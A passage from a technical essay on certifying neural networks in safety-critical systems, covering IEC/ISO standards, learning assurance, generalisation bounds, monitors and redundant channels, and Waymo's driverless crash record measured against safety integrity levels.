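| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no automatic decisions | A network that reports a dirty camera lens |
| B1, B2 | Only helps to develop the safety system, which can (B1) or cannot (B2) then make automatic decisions | A tool that helps to write the braking software |
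| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A speed adviser that changes how often the train must brake for obstacles |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separated well enough to have no effect on it | A passenger counter |

TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can build and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but developers can find additional methods to fill the gap. For Class III, nobody knows of adequate methods, so TR 5469 offers no route to approval at any usage level from A1 to C. At these levels, it also requires all learning to stop before the system enters service.

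Parts of a single component can belong to different classes. The library that multiplies and adds the detector's weights is ordinary code and belongs in Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be in Class II or III. According to an annex on the techniques in Part 3, coding standards suit the library but are very difficult to apply to the model, formal verification is hardly possible for a whole AI system, and a goal such as "detect all pedestrians" is difficult to specify. Probabilistic testing, which has more in common with operating history than with a design review, applies well to neural networks. The team sets a target probability, specifies a test set and measures the network against it.

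The weak point in TR 5469 is the line between Class II and Class III. A supplier who puts the detector in Class II assumes that adequate methods exist, but the assessor needs to find out whether they do. TR 5469 gives no measurement for deciding this.

### Ladkin's objection about adaptive control

TR 5469 describes an AI system as a model combined with an algorithm. The model holds information that the algorithm uses to produce an output, such as a prediction. In the train's detector, the weights are the model, and the routine that multiplies and adds them is the algorithm. The algorithm has to be correct, but engineers can often handle it under IEC 61508 because it resembles a software library.

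In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) argues that the description does not fit adaptive control, one of the earliest uses of neural networks in safety-critical systems. In the early 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 whose network changed the control commands so that the pilot could fly normally even without some control surfaces. In Ladkin's diagram of such a system, sensor data feed a model of the aircraft and its surroundings, which the controller uses to command the actuators. The learning takes place in the controller, which would be an ordinary algorithm under TR 5469. Nobody could treat the controller as a library, because a wrong command from it can cause an accident.

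The objection depends on treating the controller's representation of the aircraft as the "model" in TR 5469. If the model is instead the weights inside the controller, the F-15 example fits TR 5469 about as well as the train example does. TR 5469 defines "model" broadly enough to allow this reading, and it does not define "algorithm". A controller that continues to learn in flight still does not fit usage level A1, because TR 5469 allows only finished learning at that level. So Ladkin is right that TR 5469 gives makers of such controllers little help, even if the architecture is not the main reason.

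He suggests identifying the questions a system will use its model to answer, then checking whether the answers are accurate. A model can be accurate even in a domain where questions do not always have definite answers. One example is a network that looks for abnormalities in medical scans. People judge its accuracy by experience and by comparison with experts, so on this view the assessor again needs measurements of its performance.

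### Standards for machines, cars and railways

ISO and IEC are developing the ISO/IEC 22440 series to turn the guidance in TR 5469 into something an assessor can apply. Part 1 contains requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. All three parts were still drafts in 2025.

Some specialists doubt that a list of methods for each SIL can work for learned software. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) instead proposes an assurance case, a structured argument that the measures chosen for a particular system are sufficient. ISO/PAS 8800, published for road vehicles in December 2024, also makes an assurance argument central. It supplements the car standard ISO 26262 with guidance on safety requirements, data and testing for AI.

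The train's supplier has to deal with EN 50716, the European standard for railway software. Its table has a row for "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning", so the supplier cannot argue that the row concerns only fault correction. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* presents a draft amendment, which went out for comment in April 2026 with a deadline of 26 June. Publication is due in April 2027. The amendment adds guidance, including on AI tools that help developers, but no new technical requirements. The table will still apply to software that runs on the train.

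Under the draft, a supplier whose learned function needed a SIL would have to develop the training algorithm and the untrained model by the standard's normal methods, then add measures to ensure the integrity of the training and the trained network. The draft also lists four problems that the railway drafters are not confident anyone can solve, even with techniques now under development. Developers have to collect sufficiently complete training data, verify software whose structure they cannot analyse, establish that the network has learned the right function, and deal with adversarial attacks, in which someone makes small changes to an input to cause a wrong answer.

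### Learning assurance in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has worked out the process in more detail under the name "learning assurance", which means planned control and checking of data, training and the trained model. EASA developed the steps with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight software with neural networks and so has a commercial interest in a route to certification. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the results.

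Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and the matching tests coming up the other. EASA adds steps for data and learning in the middle, which makes a W.

The team first derives requirements for the data from the requirements for the whole system. These might specify the types of aircraft, distances, weather and sun positions that the images must cover. Engineers then collect and label the images and divide them into sets for training, validation and testing. Before training, they choose the candidate network designs, the measures of performance and the rule for selecting one of the candidates. They train the candidates and compare them on the validation images, often many times.

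The team runs the selected model on the test images, which it has not yet used. This gives evidence of generalisation, that is, that the network performs about as well on new images as on those used to develop it. The team passes any failures to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole aircraft. Cima and colleagues warn that evaluating several models on the test set needs careful control, because engineers who pick the model with the best score may pick one that scored well by chance.

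The network then has to run on the aircraft's computer, which usually differs from the machines used for training. Engineers may convert the network for this computer, for example by rounding the weights to save memory. The earlier tests covered the network before this conversion, so the team checks that the converted version is still accurate enough, produces its output in time and fits in memory. Finally, independent reviewers check whether the team used the data correctly throughout and whether the data met the requirements set for them.

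According to Christensen and colleagues, EASA also expects numerical limits on how much worse a network may perform on new inputs, and evidence that it behaves stably throughout its operational design domain. EASA does not consider statistical testing sufficient for these objectives, because no finite test set can cover every input. Exhaustive checking can provide the missing evidence for a small network that can be compared with a table, but not for one that processes camera images. Christensen and colleagues also report that developers have reconciled machine learning with conventional aviation processes up to design assurance level C for a few uses, such as recognising runway signs. They say standard methods are insufficient at levels A and B.

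None of this is binding yet. EASA published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025 and invited comments until February 2026. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing a joint process standard, which SAE calls AS6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues still described it as forthcoming.

### A generalisation bound, worked through

A generalisation bound is an upper limit, at a stated confidence, on a network's error rate on new cases. It is calculated from the network's results on known cases. If the bound were low enough, a supplier could use the training results as evidence for a SIL.

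The simplest bound extends the zero-failure formula, which puts an upper limit of about 3/n on the error rate, at 95% confidence, after n independent cases without an error. The formula assumes engineers stopped changing the network before they saw those cases.

Training, however, chooses the network because it does well on the training cases. Suppose the weights could be set in M different ways, each giving a possible network. Some of these networks are bad but would get all n cases right by luck. For any one network with an error rate above p, the chance of this is at most exp(−pn), so the chance that at least one such network does it is no more than

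M × exp(−pn).

Setting this to 0.05 gives the bound

p = (ln M + ln 20) ÷ n.

If a network has one million 8-bit weights, M is 2 to the power of 8,000,000 and ln M is about 5.5 million. Even if the network makes no errors on a million training cases, the bound on its error rate is 5.5, or 550%, which is uninformative. The table compares how many error-free cases the bound requires with how many a test on fresh data requires.

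| Error limit | Fresh cases | Training cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 (upper limit of SIL 1 on demand) | 30 | 55 million |
| 1 in 1,000 (upper limit of SIL 3 on demand) | 3,000 | 5.5 billion |
| 1 in a million (the city tram at SIL 1) | 3 million | 5.5 trillion |

The bound is loose because it allows for every possible setting of the weights, although training would never produce most of them. Researchers get tighter bounds by favouring networks that training is likely to produce or that have a short description. If a coding scheme chosen in advance could describe the trained network in 10,000 bits, ln M would fall to about 6,900. The supplier would then need 6.9 million training cases for a limit of 1 in 1,000, still 2,300 times as many as in a fresh test. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy calculated error bounds of roughly 16% to 22% for small networks that sorted handwritten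 digits into two groups. The measured error was about 3%. This was an advance, since earlier bounds for such networks had mostly exceeded 100%, but even SIL 1 allows at most a 10% probability of failure on demand.

In practice, the useful number comes from the test set. If engineers use the same test images to select the best of 100 networks, the formula gains a ln 100 term and the limit rises from 3/n to 7.6/n. This increase is modest, provided the networks were all finished before the test. But the supplier is now relying on the same arithmetic as someone with an operating log, so the test cases must be independent and representative of use. The supplier also needs just as much evidence, though it can be gathered before service begins.

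### From a good process to a failure rate

No known measurement links following learning assurance to a particular rate of dangerous failure. A supplier could complete every step and still have a detector that misses one person in 1,000. Within the process, an assessor would have only the test results to distinguish that rate from one in a million.

Supporters of learning assurance can reply that assurance for conventional software also lacks measured failure rates. IEC 61508 links methods to failure rates by agreement, and DO-178C gives no failure rate for software that meets its objectives. An assessor who accepts those standards cannot consistently reject learning assurance just because it lacks a measured failure rate. This reply is fair, but it does not show that the two processes prevent failures equally well.

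A reviewer of a network can find missing images, wrong labels, test images that slipped into the training set, or errors introduced by converting the weights. These faults cause failures and are worth removing. But the reviewer cannot read the weights to check the network's responses, the way a reviewer of ordinary software can read the code. Learning assurance also lacks the long service record that gives aviation's conventional methods some support.

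Researchers could measure the effect of the process more easily for networks than for ordinary programs, because training is largely automatic. They could train 100 detectors with full control of the data and 100 without, then compare them on the same 100,000 fresh encounters. Writing 200 flight control programs would cost too much. This could show whether careful data management reduces the miss rate from, say, 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. At one miss in ten million, most detectors in both groups would probably have a perfect score, the same difficulty that Butler and Finelli found in experiments on highly reliable programs. Researchers could therefore measure the benefit of the process at modest levels, where direct testing is already practical, but assessors would still have to rely on judgement at the highest levels.

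## Assurance through redundancy and monitoring

Because a SIL applies to a whole safety function, some engineers design the rest of the system so that the neural network's mistakes rarely cause harm. They then show that the whole system meets the level, rather than the network by itself. Winther and Fredriksen recommend this in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (2025). They accept the 1993 argument that testing alone cannot give enough assurance, and think a network restricted enough to count as safe would lose much of its value.

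Engineers can add a simple monitor that overrides the network, or combine several different channels that are unlikely to fail together.

### A monitor that overrules the network

Suppose a neural network drives a train and chooses its speed to save energy. Modern trains also carry automatic train protection, a conventional system that receives the train's position, its speed limit and how far the signalling allows it to travel. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) proposes keeping AI out of the protection system and building that system to SIL 4. The network could then have a lower SIL.

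The protection repeatedly calculates where the train would stop if it braked now. While that point is inside the permitted stretch of track, the network keeps control. If the point gets too close to the end of the stretch, the protection applies the brakes, whatever the network has commanded. The states from which the train can still stop in time form a safe envelope. A program can check whether the train is inside the envelope from a few measured numbers, so engineers can prove that program correct.

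Suppose the network takes the train out of the envelope at most once in 10,000 hours, and the protection fails to stop the train on at most one such occasion in 1,000. The rate of dangerous failure is then at most

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000 per hour,

which is the upper limit of SIL 3. The network's share, once in 10,000 hours, is ten times looser than the limit for SIL 1. By the zero-failure formula, 30,000 hours inside the envelope support it at 95% confidence. The fleet of 100 trains that would need 60 years to support SIL 3 for the network alone would collect those hours in about three weeks.

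The monitor also makes the operating log more reliable. It records every intervention, and most interventions are harmless, so engineers can count the network's mistakes without waiting for accidents.

The multiplication is valid only if the network cannot disable its own safeguard. In one case Winther and Fredriksen describe, a nuclear plant already has an independent system that shuts down the reactor, so engineers only have to show that a new network in the ordinary controls cannot interfere with it. A bad network would then cause needless shutdowns, which are a reliability problem rather than a safety problem.

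In other plants, the ordinary controller itself keeps the process safe. There, Winther and Fredriksen would keep the old controller as a fallback and add a monitor that gives control to either the network or the old controller in each cycle. The developer has to show that the monitor switches to the old controller before the system becomes unsafe, that the old controller can recover from that point, and that neither the network nor the monitor can make the old controller fail. Recovery may be hard to show from past experience, because the network may steer the process into states that the old controller never had to handle in service.

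A monitor can check the network's commands or the state of the process. Checking commands limits the network to what the monitor's rules allow, even when a command the rules forbid would work better. Checking the state gives the network more freedom, but it works only if the process changes slowly enough for a late intervention to succeed.

Neither kind of monitor depends on the network's weights, so Winther and Fredriksen would let the network continue learning in service. But the calculated integrity level still depends on how often the network leaves the envelope. If the network left it ten times as often after retraining, the example above would fall from the limit of SIL 3 to the limit of SIL 2.

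Monitors can also reduce productivity. In *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026), the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS describes a test for Hitachi. In simulation, a robot arm with a learned planner moved a workpiece while a human worker reached into the same space. The institute added several protective measures around the planner and ran 10,000 scenarios. Each measure increased the share of scenarios that ended safely, and all of them together worked better than any one alone. However, the safeguards sometimes intervened when the planner would have finished safely without them. Fraunhofer IKS considers the lost productivity acceptable. Even if all 10,000 scenarios had ended safely, they would support an upper limit no lower than 3 dangerous outcomes per 10,000 scenarios.

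### Where a monitor does not work

The train's obstacle detector has no simple envelope. To check a "clear track" output, a monitor would have to determine whether the track is clear, which is the problem the network was trained to solve.

Sometimes a simpler sensor is enough for an easier task. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, can trigger the brakes for any solid object on the track without distinguishing a person from a bush. Winther and Fredriksen suggest lidar or radar with simple rules for collision avoidance in cars. This is harder on a train because the sensor must detect objects from farther away. A freight train that slows by half a metre per second every second needs about 1,100 metres to stop from 120 km/h, but only about 120 metres from 40 km/h. An operator could therefore run the train slowly enough to stop within the simple sensor's range, but the service would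 be much slower.

A monitor also needs a safe state to fall back on. A train can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot. In *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications*, Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues considered a network that guides an aircraft to a runway by camera. It must not mistake a motorway for the runway during the approach or, near the ground, miss a vehicle or debris on the runway. They proposed several different monitors, including ones for unfamiliar images and brief hardware faults. If a monitor detects a problem early enough, the aircraft can climb away, but it then needs another way to land. In 2020, after building only a small part of the design, Forsberg and colleagues judged that building a real version would be extremely difficult, partly because of the monitors, and that only the most valuable uses of neural networks in safety-critical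 systems would justify the effort.

Lohn makes a similar point about software that detects unfamiliar inputs. A warning is directly useful if the system can enter a safe mode or hand control to a driver, but as automation increases, fewer systems have a driver to take over.

### Several channels and their shared failures

If no simple monitor is available, engineers can use several channels, each with its own sensor and program, and have the system brake if any channel reports an obstacle. The system then misses an obstacle only if every channel misses it.

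If two channels each fail once in 100 demands, and their failures are independent, they fail together on

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of demands, or once in 10,000.

A common-cause failure is one in which a single cause makes several supposedly independent channels fail together. Suppose a tenth of each channel's failures are of this kind. They affect 0.001 of demands, and the other failures, 0.009 for each channel, remain independent. The pair now fails on

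0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.0011 of demands,

or about once in 900. A third channel would improve this only to about once in 1,000, because the shared failures would remain.

Channels can also fail together without any shared fault, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose neither channel ever misses nine obstacles in ten, and each misses a tenth of the rest. Each channel then misses one obstacle in 100 overall. Even if their misses on the hard obstacles are independent, both channels miss one hard obstacle in 100. The pair therefore misses one obstacle in 1,000 overall, ten times the rate of one in 10,000 obtained by multiplying the channels' overall miss rates.

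Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment with 27 versions of one program shows how large this dependence can be in ordinary software. Students at two American universities wrote the versions, which decide whether to launch an interceptor missile, and six never failed. If failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 126 of the million test inputs. They failed together on 1,255, with as many as eight versions failing on the same input. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026), a paper on groups of AI agents, attributes the coincident errors in such experiments to shared specifications and difficult inputs.

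Standards give some credit for separate channels. Under the car standard ISO 26262, as Lohn explains, developers can build a level D function from two level B parts, or a level C function from a level A part and a level B part, if the parts are sufficiently independent. In his table of approximate failure rates, the rate allowed at level B is only ten times the rate allowed at level D. A tenfold difference is about what one would expect if the parts shared a tenth of their failures, so the rule relies on much less than complete independence. Under IEC 61508, two independent components with systematic capability 2 can together count as capability 3, but adding more components does not raise the grade further.

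### Whether different networks make the same mistakes

Much of the recent evidence comes from language models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports on models that judge the quality of text. Two judges built from the same base model, with training that differed only in its random starting number, had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39. On this scale, 0 means that errors are unrelated and 1 that they always coincide. Pairs of different models averaged 0.24. For two channels that each miss one obstacle in 100, a correlation of 0.24 would mean

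0.01² + 0.24 × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.0025,

or one joint miss in about 400 obstacles. At 0.37, it would be one in about 270.

Researchers have also repeated the old experiment with programs written by language models. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that the programs often fail on the same inputs, especially unusual ones. Using different models reduced these shared failures more than changing the programming language did, and rewording the instructions made almost no difference.

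*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) collects related results. Ron and colleagues found that a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. Nogueira and colleagues found that combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the models' errors were independent. Goel and colleagues found that models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable. If that also holds for networks that process camera images, combining them may add less reliability as they improve.

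These numbers don't carry over directly to obstacle detectors, but image networks show the same tendency. In 2020, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compared networks trained on ImageNet photographs and found that even networks with different designs got the same pictures wrong far more often than chance would explain. Different training alone is therefore weak evidence of independence. The case for independence is stronger when a camera is paired with radar, because darkness affects only the camera, although both may have trouble with small, distant objects.

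### The railway study that reaches SIL 3

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) applies the multiplication to driverless freight trains on open lines. It sets a limit of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, the upper limit of SIL 3. The figure comes from earlier risk analyses, where the reasoning was that a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision.

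Their detector consists of three modules with two cameras each. In each module, a neural network processes the images from one camera and a conventional program processes those from the other. The two channels have separate processors, wiring and power supplies. A module reports an obstacle if either channel does, and a fault if the channels disagree for long. The train brakes as soon as the three modules disagree, so it runs into an obstacle without warning only if all six channels miss it.

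The calculation assumes that each channel misses 4% of obstacles, and that an obstacle or a badly degraded image occurs twice a day, or once every 12 hours. One module then misses

0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 of obstacles,

which is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour. (The paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵, which does not match its inputs, and the later report by Peleska and colleagues corrects it.) For three independent modules, the rate is

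0.0016³ ÷ 12 ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

almost 300 times better than the limit. Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that the function is already certifiable for freight trains at up to 120 km/h, even with cameras alone. They have no reliable failure figures for higher speeds.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Misses per channel | 4% | Assumed; published results suggested that neither kind of channel was below 2% |
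| Obstacles or degraded images | 2 a day | Assumed |
| Faults in sensors, wiring and voters | Too rare to affect the result | Estimates that railway experts found plausible |
| Independence of the two channels in a module | Complete, apart from weather that blinds both | Assumed; the authors propose a test |
| Independence of the three modules | Complete | Assumed |

Peleska and colleagues measured none of these inputs on a train. They note that no public set of railway obstacle images existed, so they tested their analysis of neural networks on handwritten digits.

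To check a network's miss rate, Gleirscher and colleagues propose dividing obstacle images into classes that the network treats alike. Testers draw images at random until every known class has appeared, then continue until any overlooked class of missed obstacles would probably have appeared too. Mathematicians call this the coupon collector's problem, after a collector who wants one of every coupon. If an overlooked class makes up a share p of all obstacles, testers must draw about 3/p images, or only 75 for a share of 4%, to have a 95% chance of seeing it. The test therefore needs at least as many images as the zero-failure formula requires.

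Another proposed test checks whether the channels are independent. Software marks the pixels that led each channel to its answer, and a chi-squared test is used to test whether the two sets of pixels are statistically related. For example, one channel might recognise a lorry by its wheels and the other by its radiator grille. If the sets are related, engineers retrain the network. Otherwise, Gleirscher and colleagues infer that the channels' misses are independent too. That inference is weak, because two channels can rely on different details and still both fail at dusk, when all the details are faint. Gleirscher and colleagues do treat fog, snow and sandstorms as common causes of failure, but they expect at least one channel to detect that its images are unusable and stop the train.

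The result depends almost entirely on whether the channels' misses are independent. With one obstacle every 12 hours, the SIL 3 limit allows all six channels to miss the same obstacle at most about 1.2 times in a million. Each channel alone misses 40,000 in a million, so at most one in 33,000 of its misses may be shared by all six. For random hardware failures in duplicated sensors, the guidance in IEC 61508 puts the share of failures with a common cause at 1% to 10%.

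Uneven difficulty alone could also defeat the claim. If all the misses fall on the hardest tenth of obstacles, each channel misses 40% of those, and about 0.4% get past all six. The system then has 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, about 340 times the limit and too many even for SIL 1. However, the calculation assumes only one image of each obstacle. A real train would take many images as it approached, so the assumed 4% may be too high.

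The argument isn't acceptable under existing railway standards either. EN 50129 allows credit for redundancy only against random hardware faults, while a network's mistakes are systematic. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore turn to ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, which allows for mistakes that remain after training but sets no failure rate for a SIL.

The design may also stop the train too often, since a false alarm in one channel is enough to cause a disagreement. Peleska and colleagues suggest acting on the majority of the three modules once the channels have improved. If each channel had a 4% miss rate, a majority vote would give about 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, over six times the limit. To meet the limit, each channel's miss rate could be no higher than about 2.5%.

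### The history that each channel needs

In the railway design, a supplier could support the 4% limit for one channel by showing that it detected 75 obstacles without a miss. To support the SIL 3 limit for the complete detector directly, the supplier would need about 2.5 million obstacles, or 30 million hours of operation, without a joint miss. The supplier avoids collecting nearly all of that evidence by assuming that the channels fail independently.

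Engineers can instead test how well one channel covers the failures of another. Suppose a detector combines a radar with a neural network and is allowed to miss at most one obstacle in 1,000. If the radar misses one in 100, the network has to detect at least nine in ten of the obstacles that the radar misses. Testing the network on 30 such obstacles without a miss would support this at 95% confidence. In ordinary service, however, the detector would have to encounter about 3,000 obstacles for the radar to miss 30, and a direct test of the pair would need just as many.

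On a test track, engineers could set out objects that the radar is known to miss and collect 30 trials within days. The network would then need only a small record, provided that the staged objects resemble those the radar would miss in service.

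## How much evidence automated road vehicles have gathered

Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. At an average of 25 miles an hour, that is nearly 11 million hours, compared with 500,000 hours a year for the fleet of 100 trains in the earlier examples. The cars depend on neural networks to recognise other road users, so this is probably the largest published record of such networks in a job where a mistake can kill someone.

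### The RAND calculation

By the end of 2015, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles, with trained operators ready to take over. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research institute RAND, calculated how many miles it would take to show that such cars are as safe as human drivers. They started from the 32,719 people who died on US roads in 2013, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure formula, supporting that rate at 95% confidence takes

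3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years.

Those miles would show only that the cars are no worse than people. To show that they are better, the gap between the two death rates has to stand out from chance variation. If H is the human rate and λ the cars' true rate, the distance required is

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (H − λ))².

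The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the cars safer to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. If the cars are 20% safer, n is 11 billion miles, over which they would kill about 99 people. If they are 5% safer, n is 215 billion miles. The table also gives the study's results for more common events.

| What the miles must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
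|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Rate no higher than the human one, if nothing goes wrong | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes RAND, the carmaker Volvo and the supplier Mobileye for basing such estimates on a bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This matters most for very safe cars. If the cars were 90% safer than human drivers, the formula above would give 70 million miles, over which even human drivers would cause less than one death on average. An exact calculation gives about 435 million miles with at most one death. That is still far below 11 billion, so a large improvement is much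 easier to demonstrate than a small one. Evidence from outside the road tests can also change the figure of 275 million miles. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) gives two examples, in which it becomes 69 million and 476 million.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Waymo gathered most of its driverless miles after release, while running a taxi service, so its record does not contradict their conclusion.

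### Waymo's driverless record

Waymo's total was 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), so its cars covered about 100 million miles in the next six months. Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet would have needed four and a half years to drive that far.

These totals exclude miles driven with a supervising driver, which are a different kind of evidence. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles with trained operators at the wheel. An operator who brakes in time prevents a crash that would have counted against the system, so Waymo had to count simulated collisions as well as real ones.

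For the driverless miles, Waymo counts every crash in which its car made contact with something, whoever was at fault. It compares the total with police records of passenger-vehicle crashes on surface streets in the same areas, weighted towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's percentages and the numbers of crashes it says it avoided. The intervals are exact Poisson intervals that treat the human crash rate as known.

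| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% (85% to 99%) |

The improvement varies greatly by type of crash:

| Crashes with a reported injury | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
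|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published an earlier version of this comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. They found that crashes between vehicles at intersections showed the largest reduction. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, separately found that driverless Waymo cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers in the same areas and years (Jang, 2026, *Where ADS Crashes Differ*).

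Few other companies publish their mileage, so there is little comparable evidence about them. Jang therefore compares the mix of crashes instead of the rate, using 2,450 incidents that all US operators reported to the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, between 2021 and 2026. Even this is largely a study of Waymo, which had 455 of the 456 crashes from 2021 to 2024 in which nobody was operating the car, even remotely. Counting cars with remote operators as driverless raises the total to 576, of which Waymo had 79%.

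Jang finds that single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path each make up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. In the more severe rear-end crashes, other vehicles hit the automated car from behind about eight times as often as it hit the vehicle ahead. A language model sorted the crash reports into types, and its labels matched the structured records in only 74% of the cases that could be checked. These errors do not explain the single-vehicle result, but they make the turning result less certain.

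### Disputes over the comparison

Many crashes between human drivers go unreported to police, whereas Waymo has to report even slight contact. Waymo therefore adjusts the human injury-crash rate upward, using an NHTSA estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the human rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction falls from 82% to 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably favours the human drivers in those comparisons.

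Empty cars are a bigger problem because a taxi on its way to collect a passenger has nobody inside to injure. Jang finds that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the more severe crashes, 28% of the driverless ones injured somebody, compared with 44% of driverless crashes with a person aboard and 66% of crashes with human drivers. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the difference in severity. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes are also down by 82%. This is good evidence that empty cars don't explain the whole improvement. By a rough calculation, Waymo would still have about 59% fewer injury crashes if all its crashes injured people as often as those with a person aboard and the correction for unreported crashes were dropped.

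Crash counts that ignore fault also do not show how many crashes the automated cars caused. Liability insurance claims give a partial indication, because they depend on who was responsible. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with drivers of recent models with modern safety equipment.

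None of this evidence applies to roads the cars have not driven. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars use only pre-mapped urban roads. The comparison excludes motorways and covers cities with little snow. It also pools many software versions, so no single version has driven 271 million miles.

### Fatal crashes in the language of SILs

Americans died on the roads at a rate of about 1.34 per 100 million miles in 2022, and the rate has stayed between 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At an average of 25 miles an hour, the 2022 figure becomes

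1.34 ÷ 100,000,000 × 25 ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour,

or one death in about 3 million hours of driving. Numerically, that lies in the SIL 2 band, which runs from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶. The choice of speed makes little difference. At the 30 miles an hour that *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) assumes, the result is 4 × 10⁻⁷, and the average would have to be below 7.5 or above 75 miles an hour to leave the band. Some crashes kill several people and many involve several vehicles, so the rate at which a given car is in a fatal crash is slightly different, but probably still within SIL 2.

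Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes in these cities because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. The roughly three crashes with serious injury or worse include any fatal ones. The table shows the conclusions the record supports for each possible number of fatal crashes.

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Upper limit per 100 million miles, at 95% confidence | Upper limit per hour, at 25 mph |
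|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 | 1.7 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 2.3 | 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | 2.9 | 7.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

In every row the limit falls within SIL 2 by the lenient convention. But only a record with no fatal crash would put Waymo below the national death rate of 1.34. Matching that rate takes 224 million miles without a fatal crash by the zero-failure formula, and Waymo (2026) had reported more than 220 million miles by the end of March. A single fatal crash makes the comparison inconclusive, even if the car could not have avoided it. The true number could also be higher than three, because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category if it cannot obtain the police report in time.

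SIL 3 would require at most one fatal crash in 250 million miles at this speed, and supporting that claim would take 750 million miles without one. Waymo could drive that far within about two and a half years at its current pace, but probably not without a fatal crash. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man, who was then thrown against a driverless Waymo in the opposite lane and died, according to police quoted in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo's published figures don't include this crash because they don't cover Dallas. As the fleet grows, other drivers will cause more deaths involving Waymo cars. Anyone claiming SIL 3 would have to separate those deaths from the ones a better system would have prevented, and defend each decision.

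Crash counts also miss some dangerous failures, such as when the network overlooks a pedestrian who then jumps out of the way. A SIL applies to a safety function, whereas these miles test a whole vehicle with several kinds of sensor, backup systems and staff who can advise it remotely. The miles therefore do not show that a neural network alone would be good enough for SIL 2, which is what the supplier of the train's detector would like to claim.

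### Minor crashes as a stand-in for fatal ones

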